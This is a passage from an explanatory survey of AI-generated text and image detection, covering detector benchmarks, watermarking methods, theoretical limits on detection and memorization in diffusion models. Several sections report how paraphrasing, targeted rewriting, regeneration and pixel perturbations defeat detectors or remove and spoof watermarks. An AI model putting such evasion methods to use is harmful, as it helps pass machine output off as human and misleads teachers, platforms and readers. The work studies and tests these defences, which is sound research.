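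Binoculars classified three of the 11 famous texts in the test as AI-generated. The US Constitution appears so often in training data that language models can predict it almost word for word, and Binoculars gives it a score of 0.76, well inside the AI range. In languages that Falcon handles poorly, Binoculars rarely flagged human text but missed much of the AI text. Hans and colleagues don't claim that it works against someone deliberately trying to avoid detection.

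### Penn's RAID benchmark

Developers of detectors often choose their own test data, which makes their accuracy claims hard to compare. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID* as a shared test. They began with almost 15,000 human-written documents from eight domains, including news, recipes, poetry and scientific abstracts. Eleven language models then wrote a counterpart to each one.

The researchers varied how the models picked their tokens and applied 11 kinds of alterations to the output, such as misspellings, British spellings and paraphrases. The alterations simulate an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and has only one try. The collection contains about 6.3 million texts, although Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text* reports more than 10 million documents. A public leaderboard ranks detectors on the data.

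Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% and measured the share of AI texts it caught. On unaltered text, the commercial detector Originality.ai had the highest average, at 85.0%. Binoculars had the highest average among the free detectors, at 79.6%, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 66.5%.

Binoculars did particularly well at lower false positive rates (FPRs), which several competitors could not reach. ZeroGPT, for example, never had an FPR below 16.9% at any threshold. Lower rates matter because an FPR of 5% is too high for accusing individual students.

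The averages hide large differences between models. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of those from MPT-30B, an open model without chat training. Detection rates also fell by as much as 38 percentage points when the software applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. On news articles, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's texts in the easiest setting, but only 0.1% of those from the open model Mistral when the software used random sampling and a repetition penalty.

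People can use that setting without trying to evade detection. RAID shows that a detector can fail on text nobody has rewritten, simply because the model writes in an unfamiliar way. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, which tested seven detectors, including Binoculars. On unfamiliar models, subjects and prompts, the true positive rate was as low as 0% in some cases, at a false positive rate of 1%.

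### Stronger rewriting

Plain paraphrasing can make AI text easier for a modern detector to catch. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that it raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 8.57% for RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing, and by 15.03% for Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT. One likely reason is that the paraphraser is itself a language model, so its output is also AI text.

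The same study, from Feizi's group, also tested a more targeted form of rewriting. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, this rewriting reduced the true positive rate by an average of 87.88% across eight detectors, including two that look for watermarks. The reduction was 64.49% for RADAR and 98.96% for Fast-DetectGPT. The text usually lost only a little quality, according to automated ratings.

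Success against ordinary paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand software designed to defeat detectors.

### Watermarks tied to meaning

A good paraphrase changes the tokens but not the meaning, so several newer watermarks mark whole sentences instead of individual tokens. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and a separate program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A secret key divides the possible lists into allowed and disallowed regions, and the software keeps a candidate whose list falls in an allowed region. A reworded sentence usually has a similar meaning, so its list often stays in the same region.

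Early versions were vulnerable when someone rewrote a whole document, because changing the order of the sentences can break the watermark. In SemStamp, the allowed regions depend on the previous sentence, and in PMark they depend on the sentence's position. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same region for every sentence in an answer. The detector isn't given that region, so it infers it from the direction in which most of the sentences lean.

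Huo and colleagues compared their method, SAMark, with other watermarks, including SynthID-Text, a token-level watermark from Google. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for text that the open model Mistral Small 3.1 generated from prompts based on a collection of books. "Strict paraphrase" means that the rewriter also tried to avoid the original wording.

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrase | Strict paraphrase | Translated and back |
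|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| SemStamp | 96.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 58.6% |
| PMark | 98.0% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| SAMark | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

SAMark's advantage over the green list is greatest when the rewriting is most thorough. On a collection of web pages, SAMark scored 78.6% and the green list 77.7% after a plain paraphrase. After a strict paraphrase, SAMark scored 76.8% and the green list 29.0%. On the unedited texts, SAMark did slightly worse, at 94.5% against 100%.

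Writing several candidates for every sentence takes a lot of computation. SAMark generates about 47 tokens for each one it keeps, while the green list generates only one. The evidence on text quality is mixed. For the web texts, an AI judge preferred SAMark's version to unmarked text in 82% of direct comparisons, but it gave SAMark a slightly worse average rank than unmarked text when it ranked all the methods together.

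Independent researchers soon found that SAMark was less robust against an attack designed for meaning-based watermarks. In *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed the rewritten text and the rewriting preserved at least 90% of the content by their measure. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on 32.6% of documents watermarked with SAMark and on up to 47.9% for the other three meaning-based watermarks they tested.

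Diaa and colleagues' own watermark, k-SwordStamp, divides text where the meaning changes instead of at punctuation, so splitting or merging sentences has less effect. It also chooses sentences that lie farther inside the allowed regions. Their strongest attack without access to the detector succeeded on 10.8% of documents with this watermark. An attacker with the detector and its secret key succeeded on 39.7%, compared with 65.5% for the older watermark that k-SwordStamp is based on.

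These results suggest that it is better to tie a watermark to a text's meaning than to its exact wording, but companies have so far chosen methods that need less computation. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, and Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will use a version of it, as Diaa and colleagues note. Huo and colleagues tested an open-source implementation, so their low detection rates may not match those of the commercial systems. The comparison still suggests that a watermark can work very well on copied text but poorly after paraphrasing.

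### Commercial detectors in 2026

Current commercial detectors do much better on ordinary text than many of the tools in RAID did. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT's release, and AI passages from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 297 AI passages written from a simple prompt, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

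Pangram and GPTZero also wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%, of which 16 were fiction. The zero error counts are encouraging, but as in the original watermark test, the sample is too small to confirm a very low false positive rate. The passages also came from only 99 writers, all well known, so the test provides little information about students or people writing in a second language. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, found that detectors generally performed poorly on new human-written texts in high-risk domains, and that their rankings changed considerably with the data and the measure.

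AI text was harder to detect when it imitated a particular writer. When Epoch AI gave the models five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the resulting passages, GPTZero missed 11% and Originality.ai missed 18%. The detectors missed scientific writing most often, at rates of 24% to 29%. Some of these misses were verdicts of "mixed" human and AI writing, which Epoch AI also counted as misses.

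Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing, but Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on text from "humanizer" tools, which rewrite AI text to make it seem human. Pangram remained accurate on that text and mostly accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, while the other detectors' results varied from case to case. This is good evidence that Pangram can withstand at least some tools a student could easily buy. However, Pangram was not among the eight detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked, so we don't know whether it would withstand their stronger rewriting.

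## Is reliable detection of AI text possible in principle?

In spring 2023, two groups at Maryland studied how well the best possible detector could perform, and within a month they published answers that seemed to conflict. Feizi's group proved that every detector's performance has an upper limit, which falls as AI text becomes more similar to human text. Huang's group, working with Amrit Singh Bedi and Dinesh Manocha, argued that detection is almost always possible if the detector sees enough text from the same source. Both arguments use the same measure of similarity.

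### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For example, suppose people end 60% of their emails with "Best" and 40% with "Regards", while a chatbot uses "Best" 70% of the time and "Regards" 30%. Each probability differs by 10 percentage points, so the TV is 0.1. In general,

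TV = ½ Σ |P_AI(x) − P_human(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible outcome x. When the task is to detect AI text, each x is a complete document.

The texts that a detector flags are an event like any other. Its probability of flagging an AI text can therefore exceed its probability of flagging a human text by at most the TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

In the email example, a detector that flags "Best" catches 70% of the chatbot's emails but also flags 60% of people's. If both sources are equally common, it is wrong 45% of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible in this example. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the general formula for this minimum, (1 − TV)/2. A better algorithm can bring a detector's error closer to the minimum but not below it.

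### The ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues used this limit to derive a ceiling on the AUROC. The curve in its name plots the TPR against the FPR and can't rise above FPR + TV or above 1, so

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.1, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than guessing, and the best detector may not reach it. In the email example, the highest possible AUROC is 0.55.

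Accusations against individuals require a stricter standard. To catch 90% of AI texts at an FPR of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. At a TV of 0.5, the ceiling on the AUROC is 0.875, but no detector could catch more than 51% of AI texts at a 1% FPR.

The theorem applies to any two distributions, however similar or different. To conclude that detection will become harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also had to assume that better models produce text closer to human text.

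### Are better models harder to detect?

Nobody can calculate the exact TV for real documents, because there are too many possible texts. In their June 2023 version, Sadasivan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human and AI passages and used its TPR minus its FPR to estimate TV. For passages of 25 to 100 tokens, the estimates fell as the GPT-2 models got larger. The results for three GPT-3 models were less consistent. When their output was compared with ordinary web text, the most capable model had the lowest estimate, but the middle one had a higher estimate than the weakest.

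A later version of the paper sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. The distances were again smaller for larger GPT-2 models. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because both methods capture only part of the difference between the texts. A lower estimate may just mean that the remaining differences are harder for the method to detect.

Recent results suggest that the ordinary output of much better models is still far from human text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose models to judge documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. By the inequality above, the TV between the two collections must be at least about 0.97. More capable models were also better at judging who had written a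 text and who had supplied its ideas, with a correlation of 0.94 between general capability and accuracy across 61 models.

Detection was less reliable when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. On a smaller sample of such texts, Gemini 4 Carbon identified the prose as AI-written 78.6% of the time. Some of these texts were human drafts with very light AI edits, so whether some of the misses are errors depends on what counts as AI writing.

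These findings count against the prediction that AI text in general will become undetectable. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes a strong form of that prediction, arguing that detection will stop being possible once models imitate human writing closely enough. Feizi's group had a narrower concern. In 2023 it acknowledged that most public models were not designed to avoid detection, but it pointed to services that were and expected them to improve along with the models. The group's later success with targeted rewriting supports this concern, even though detectors now do very well on unedited text.

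### What more samples can do

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, considered a different task: deciding whether a person or a bot runs a Twitter account. The detector can examine many posts instead of one. If it has n independent samples, all from the same source, the relevant distance is the TV between the joint distributions of the n samples. This distance approaches 1 exponentially fast:

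TVₙ = 1 − e^(−nC + o(n)).

Here C is the Chernoff information, a positive number that measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows.

A single email ending is very weak evidence of who wrote it, but 122 endings are much stronger evidence. On average, a person in the example would use "Best" in 73 of them and the chatbot in 85. The total variation (TV) distance between the two joint distributions is about 0.75, and a detector that counts the endings has an AUROC of about 0.95.

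For a target AUROC of A, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed grows as

(1/TV²) log(1/(1 − A)).

At a total variation distance of 0.1 and a target of 0.95, this gives 100 × log 20, or about 300 samples, up to a constant factor. Halving the distance would quadruple the number of samples.

The constant matters in practice. The more precise formula in their proof gives about 369 samples, but it assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, and the email example is a counterexample. A safer calculation starts from the lowest AUROC the best detector can have, (1 + TVₙ)/2. It gives about 600 samples, which would be enough for any two distributions with a TV of 0.1. Some pairs need far fewer, as in the email example, where 122 are enough.

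An AUROC of 0.95 is also too low for many decisions. In the email example, it corresponds to catching only about 50% of the chatbots at a false positive rate of 1%. Catching 90% at that rate would take about 300 emails.

Experiments with real text support the general claim that more text makes detection easier. As passages got longer, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 on two collections. Paraphrasing reduced performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to classify. In another test, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the experiment is not a clean test of the formula.

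The University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023) presents Huang's view partly as a case for training detectors on more examples. More training can bring a detector closer to the limit on its performance. In the theorem, "more samples" means more text from the source under suspicion, which is needed to raise that limit.

### When extra samples don't help

Posts from one account are rarely independent. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that a detector that misjudges one post will probably misjudge similar ones. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, in which ρ (rho) measures how strongly each sample depends on earlier ones in its group. The theorem helps only when the dependence is weak. At a TV of 0.1, with posts in groups of ten, the proof requires ρ below about 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1.

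Individual habits are a more basic problem. Someone who ends 70% of their emails with "Best" looks exactly like the chatbot in the example, and reading a thousand more of their emails would only confirm the 70%. The first theorem assumes that each human sample comes from the whole human population, but an account usually contains one person's writing.

A bot's operator can also mix in human posts. If a random half of the account's posts come from people, the TV for each post halves, and the formula requires four times as many samples. If the TV was originally 0.1, the estimate rises from 300 to 1,200.

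Collecting more samples may be impossible for student essays. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several versions of an essay just to test whether AI wrote it.

### Is human text one distribution?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues in Goldstein's group challenged the choice of distributions. They said Feizi's group had assumed that a detector must distinguish a model from a randomly chosen person, and that developers train the model to write like that person. Most companies want something else, such as clear and factual text in a professional voice. A model that always wrote in one person's voice would also be easy to distinguish from the general population, because few people write that way.

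Feizi's group replied that its theorem holds for any two distributions, including one person's writing and the output of a model that an attacker has trained to imitate that person. This answers the mathematical objection but makes the result less general in practice, because a low TV between one student and a model trained on that student's essays is weak evidence of a low TV between students and an ordinary chatbot.

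Schnell argues that neither human nor AI writing has a single natural distribution. A detector for general use has to work for many kinds of writers and many models, and success with one pairing of writer and model doesn't guarantee success with another. He contrasts two studies of English essays. In the first, by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven general detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary. In the second, detectors built specifically for a standardized graduate admissions test separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

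One response is to learn what AI text looks like and classify everything else as human, rather than treating human writing as a single class. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) proposes this approach and reports that AI texts form a relatively tight cluster, while human texts vary more. The method avoids having to collect examples of every human style, but a person whose writing falls inside the AI cluster could still be falsely accused.

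### Differences that exist but can't be found

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also argued that a large total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text doesn't guarantee that detection is practical. They gave the example of a model whose random number generator always starts from the same number, or seed. Such a model gives exactly one answer to each prompt. A person would almost never write that answer word for word, so the TV is close to 1 and a nearly perfect detector exists in theory. But someone without access to the model doesn't know which answer to look for.

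Sadasivan and colleagues extended their theorem to such pseudorandom models. A good generator produces numbers that no practical test can distinguish from truly random ones. A detector with realistic computing power therefore does almost no better than it would if the model's choices were truly random, so nearly the same limit applies. Both groups accept that a difference between human and AI text can exist without being useful to a detector, but they disagree about which obstacle matters more. Feizi's group emphasizes that the difference may shrink, while Goldstein's group emphasizes that researchers may not know how to describe it.

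A watermark addresses both problems by increasing the TV and giving the detector a simple rule for finding the difference. In the Maryland group's original test, about 80% of the tokens in watermarked text were green, compared with an expected 50% in human text. For a detector that uses only color, the TV is therefore about 0.3 per token. If tokens are treated as independent samples, the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues implies that the detector needs about 33 tokens to reach an AUROC of 0.95, up to the same constant.

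Feizi's group accepts that a watermark can raise the upper limit on detector performance almost to 1, but argues that an ideal paraphraser, choosing freely among all texts with the same meaning, could remove the watermark. Goldstein's group replied in 2023 that nobody had built such a paraphraser.

### How the claims have changed

Feizi's group published its paper in a journal in 2025, with the new subtitle *Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks*. In the June 2023 version, the group had called the theorem an impossibility result and concluded that the best detector would be only marginally better than guessing against a sufficiently advanced model. The theorem's inequality has not changed, but the journal abstract is more cautious. Sadasivan and colleagues report there that detectors differ in their sensitivity to attack, that repeated paraphrasing can greatly reduce detection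 rates, and that the theory offers insights into the "fundamental challenges" of detection.

Newer theory focuses more on controlling errors on a single passage. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) sets its threshold using the martingale central limit theorem, which describes sums whose terms can depend on earlier terms. This suits text better than assuming independence because each token depends on the ones before it. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) treats AI text as a mixture of the outputs of many models, so the detector doesn't have to target just one. Both approaches still require choosing a human population for comparison, and a guarantee for one group of writers may not hold for another.

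### Essays, long documents and accounts

For a single essay, the relevant result is the ceiling from Feizi's group. The total variation distance (TV) should be measured between essays of that length by similar students and the AI essays they might submit, including paraphrased ones. This distance may be very high for unedited chatbot text and much lower for text that someone has rewritten to avoid detection. A teacher who needs more evidence can ask the student to explain the argument or apply it to a new example, as Schnell suggests. This tests understanding, which may be what the teacher most wants to assess, but it doesn't prove who wrote the essay.

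A long document falls between the two theorems. The ceiling applies to the document as a whole, and the best possible detector can't do worse with the full text than with an excerpt. How quickly detection improves with length depends on how much new information each passage adds and whether the same source wrote all of it. The sample-size argument is strongest for watermarked text, because a secret key makes the colors of human-written tokens close to random, apart from repeated phrases.

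The answer from Huang's group applies best to an account with hundreds of posts, especially one that publishes unedited AI text on many subjects. Unlike a teacher with one essay, a platform can wait for more posts before it acts. But it still has to allow for people with unusual habits and for operators who mix human and AI posts, so the number of posts alone is a poor measure of how much evidence it has.

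## Do image generators copy their training data, and can their output be watermarked?

Image generators learn from enormous collections of pictures, often without anyone checking who owns the rights. Goldstein's group at Maryland found that a generator sometimes reproduces one of these pictures almost exactly. The group also designed a watermark for generated pictures, and Feizi's and Huang's groups tested how well such watermarks survive attempts to remove them.

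### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, is a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with nothing but random noise, asks the network what noise it contains, removes some of it and repeats, often for 50 steps. At each step the network makes one prediction with the user's caption and one with an empty caption. The software combines them as

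n(empty) + s × [n(caption) − n(empty)],

where n is the predicted noise and s is a strength setting, often 7.5. The difference in brackets is the caption's pull on the picture. The starting noise matters too. One caption usually produces different pictures from different starting noise, while different captions with the same starting noise often produce similar layouts and colors.

### How often generated pictures match training images

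In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a picture as copied if it contained an object or background identical to one in a training image, apart from small changes such as a flip. Imitating a style did not count. To search for copies automatically, they compared ten programs on ten collections of pictures with known matches. One of the best was SSCD, which converts each picture into a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which is close to 1 for near-identical pictures. The researchers saw a significant amount of copying in pairs that scored above 0.5.

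They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 9,000 pictures from the captions of randomly chosen training images. About 170 of these, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 against some training image. Certain phrases were especially likely to produce copies. Captions containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time.

The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed some copies. But captions taken from the training data may produce more copies than ordinary prompts. In their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) therefore used 100,000 prompts written by real users. They ran these through the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1 and searched about 400 million images, roughly 40% of the dataset. About 1,200 of the generated pictures,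 or 1.2%, scored above 0.5.

Some of those 1,200 were false matches between pictures with simple textures, and the unsearched 60% of the dataset probably contained more matches. The 1.2% is therefore a rough estimate of how often ordinary users receive a partial copy.

Models trained on few pictures copied much more. In the 2022 study, a generator trained on 300 photographs of faces mostly reproduced them. One trained on 3,000 did so occasionally, and one trained on the full collection of about 30,000 produced similar faces but no exact copies among its closest matches. A generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, showed no significant copying in 100,000 pictures. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than 2 billion images, so a shortage of data could not explain its copies.

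### Duplicated images and captions

Duplicates in the training data may explain some of the copying, because the model trains on those images more often, but they can't explain all of it. In the 2022 study, closely matched training images appeared 34.1 times on average in the searched collection, compared with 11.6 times for a random image. But the small face generators copied images that probably had no duplicates, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 still copied after its developers had removed many duplicates from its training data.

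The follow-up found that captions are similarly important. Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely reproduced heavily duplicated images only if their captions were also similar. Somepalli and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on a small set of photographs with different kinds of captions. The model copied least when every photograph had the caption "An image" and most when each had its own description. Captions of six random tokens fell in between. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory.

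Surprisingly, adding more duplicates of a picture reduced copying when each duplicate had a different caption, presumably because the model didn't learn to link the picture to any single caption.

It also suggests varying the captions to reduce copying. The researchers measured copying by the similarity score that 5% of generated pictures exceeded. For a model trained on duplicated images with duplicated captions, this score was 0.663. Giving each training image 20 additional machine-written captions lowered it to 0.470. Adding or replacing random words in the user's prompt lowered it only to 0.555, but that method works on a model that has already been trained. Neither method reduced picture quality much in these tests.

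### Detecting a copy during generation

A company could also block prompts that are likely to produce copies, but it is hard to list them all. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, yet other prompts could still reproduce it. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a warning sign inside the model. Yuxin Wen, a Maryland researcher, did the work during an internship at Sony AI.

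If a model has memorized a picture, the right caption leads to it from almost any starting noise. The caption must then be pulling unusually hard. The detector measures the average size of that pull over T steps:

d = (1/T) Σ ‖n(caption) − n(empty)‖.

A high d suggests the picture will be a copy. The model already computes both predictions, so the test needs almost no extra computation. The test also doesn't need the training images, so an outside party could run it without seeing private data.

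Wen and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts known to produce copies in the first version of Stable Diffusion, and on 2,000 they assumed did not. After one step of generating one picture, which took 0.2 seconds, the detector had an AUROC of 0.960 and caught 76.0% of the memorized prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. After ten steps it caught 94.4%. A version of an earlier method, which generates 16 pictures and checks whether they are nearly identical, caught 52.3% and took about 40 seconds.

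Many of the flags could be false. If 1% of 10,000 prompts led to copies, the one-step test would correctly flag 76 prompts and wrongly flag 99. A false flag is less serious here than falsely accusing a student, because the software can adjust the prompt instead of refusing it.

The researchers propose three ways to use the signal:

- The software can calculate which tokens contribute most to the pull and ask the user to change them. These tokens are often hard to guess, and some are punctuation marks or trivial words.
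- It can adjust the numbers that represent the prompt until the pull at the first step is low enough. This takes at most six seconds in their setup.
- During training, it can skip any image whose caption already has an unusually strong pull. This made training about 10% longer.

They tested the last two on models trained 200 times on each of 200 images. Both reduced copying while keeping the pictures closer to the prompts than adding random words did. A stronger correction reduces copying further but makes the picture follow the prompt less closely. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) later derived a theoretical limit on how much the final picture can differ from the memorized one.

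### Tree-Ring: a watermark in the starting noise

Most older image watermarks make small changes to a finished picture. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) instead put the mark in the noise the generator starts from. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an array of numbers as a sum of waves. The values at the center of the transform describe the broadest waves.

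1. The software draws random noise and computes its Fourier transform.
2. It replaces the values in a small circle at the center with a secret key. In the main version, the key is a set of concentric rings, each with its own random value.
3. It reverses the transform and generates a picture from the resulting noise in the usual way.
4. To test a picture, the detector runs the generation process backwards, using an empty caption, to estimate the starting noise.
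5. It computes the Fourier transform of that estimate and compares the circle with the key.

The modified noise is still close to ordinary random noise, so the picture looks normal. Its layout may differ slightly from the one the model would otherwise have made, but a viewer has no way to notice.

The rings help the mark survive rotation, because rotating an array also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same at every angle. The experiments suggest that this mostly still works when someone rotates the finished picture instead of the noise, though it isn't obvious that it should.

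To decide whether a picture carries the mark, the detector computes

η = (1/σ²) Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²,

where kᵢ are the key's values, yᵢ are the recovered values and σ² is the average of |yᵢ|². A low η means a close match. For an unmarked picture, Wen and colleagues assume that the recovered values are random Gaussian noise. In that case η follows a known distribution, the noncentral chi-square, and the detector can calculate how often chance would produce a value that low.

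For example, a circle with a radius of 10 contains about 314 values. If the key's values are about as large as ordinary noise, η should average about 628 for unmarked pictures, with a standard deviation of about 43. An η of 450 would be about four standard deviations below that average, which would be strong evidence that the picture is marked.

### Rotation, compression and cropping

Wen and colleagues generated 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures in each run and altered them in six ways, including a 75-degree rotation, heavy JPEG compression, and cropping followed by enlargement. They compared the ring key with a key of zeros, a key of unstructured random values, and RivaGAN, an older watermark that uses neural networks. The first four columns of numbers show the AUROC. The last shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%, averaged over the unaltered pictures and all six alterations.

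| Watermark | Unaltered | Rotated | Compressed | Cropped | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, rings | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 69.4% |
| Tree-Ring, zeros | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 71.5% |
| Tree-Ring, random | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 70.2% |
| RivaGAN | 0.999 | 0.173 | 0.981 | 0.999 | 44.8% |

The random key has no rotational symmetry, and its detector did no better than chance on rotated pictures. The zeros pattern did well but slightly lowered picture quality, and it allows only one key. The rings pattern had the highest average AUROC, at 0.975, but its detector still missed about 30% of watermarked pictures at a 1% false positive rate.

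The result for rotation may also be fragile. *Invisible Watermarks*, a 2024 reproduction, matched the original performance on unaltered pictures but had an AUROC of only 0.463 after rotation. Changing the version of Stable Diffusion and other settings did not improve this. The score is close to the original result for the random key, so the reproduction may have lost the benefit of the rings.

Checking a picture for a Tree-Ring watermark requires running the generation process backwards. Only someone with the model can do this, so a newspaper would have to send pictures to the model's owner for testing. The process must also use a step-by-step method called DDIM. The detector has trouble telling different keys apart, according to earlier work that *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites, so a company could use Tree-Ring to show that its model made a picture, but probably not to identify which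 of its many customers requested it.

### A trade-off between missed marks and false alarms

Ordinary edits are a mild test. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), from Feizi's group, considered someone who adds random noise to a picture and has a program clean it up. They proved that no detector can then avoid both kinds of error if the watermark is subtle:

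missed marks + false alarms ≥ 1 − erf(r / (2√2)), with r = W√a / √(1 − a).

The two terms on the left are rates between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to turn the set of unmarked pictures into the set of marked ones. The number a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, so r measures the size of the watermark relative to the strength of the noise. The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 as r grows.

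At r = 1, the two error rates must add up to at least 62%, so a detector with a 1% FPR would miss at least 61% of the marked pictures. At r = 4, the minimum total is only about 5%. This is the same kind of limit that Feizi's group proved for text, since the noise reduces the total variation distance between marked and unmarked pictures. Cleaning up the picture afterwards can't increase that distance again.

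In tests on 100 photographs, this treatment lowered the AUROC of several subtle watermarks below 0.65 with little visible change. It had little effect on Tree-Ring, and the theorem gives no useful limit for that method because its pictures differ so much from their unmarked counterparts. This doesn't prove Tree-Ring safe, since Saberi and colleagues estimated W by comparing each marked picture with its counterpart, which can overstate the true distance between the two collections.

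A different attack did defeat Tree-Ring by changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps. This lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.14, so it usually ranked marked pictures below unmarked ones. StegaStamp, which uses a neural network to add a mark to a finished picture, was more robust. The attack needed changes of 12 steps to make StegaStamp's detector no better than guessing, and changes that large may be visible.

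Saberi and colleagues also showed that image watermarks, like text watermarks, can be spoofed. They made real photographs pass as watermarked, which lowered the AUROC of every watermark they tested this way.

Detectors that identify AI-made images without using a watermark face a related limit. A second theorem shows that the more noise a detector can tolerate without changing its classifications, the lower its maximum AUROC, unless real and fake images are very different. In experiments with manipulated faces, AUROC fell as the researchers made the detectors more tolerant of noise.

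### WAVES: testing watermarks on equal terms

Earlier studies of image watermarks used different attacks, pictures and error rates, so their results were hard to compare. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Huang's group whose co-authors include Goldstein, applied 26 attacks to three watermarks. The attacks were ordinary distortions, regeneration of the picture by another model, and small changes designed to mislead a detector. The benchmark uses three sets of 5,000 pictures and measures the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, a limit ten times stricter than the Tree-Ring paper's. It also combines eight measures of picture quality, because an attack is of little use if it ruins the picture.

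Besides Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, the benchmark includes Stable Signature, which builds the mark into the part of the generator that produces the final pixels. The table gives TPRs for six of the attacks, averaged over several strengths.

| Attack | StegaStamp | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 35.7% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Cropping and resizing | 54.0% | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| JPEG compression | 99.8% | 92.9% | 79.3% |
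| Blur | 41.4% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| Regeneration | 94.3% | 61.2% | 0.1% |
| Misleading changes, shared encoder | 100.0% | 44.8% | 99.8% |

StegaStamp ranked first overall, Tree-Ring second and Stable Signature last, but the best choice depends on the expected attack. Stable Signature almost always survived cropping, so a news archive that mostly receives cropped pictures might prefer it despite its rank. Regeneration removed it almost completely because the new picture came from a different generator. The strongest blurs also did the most damage to the pictures, so the results for blur are less worrying than they look.

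In the last row of the table, the attacker has the same image encoder as the generator. Tree-Ring is especially vulnerable to this attack because its detector relies on that encoder to recover the starting noise. An and colleagues therefore advise companies not to build watermarked generators around publicly available encoders. They say commercial systems such as DALL·E 3 have been built this way.

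StegaStamp's robustness probably comes from its training, which included simulated damage from printing and photographing pictures. Other watermarks could use similar training, but StegaStamp can leave visible flaws in a picture. Identifying the user who generated a picture was harder than detecting the watermark. The benchmark simulated up to a million users, and attacks became more effective as the number of users grew.

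### The "Erasing the Invisible" challenge

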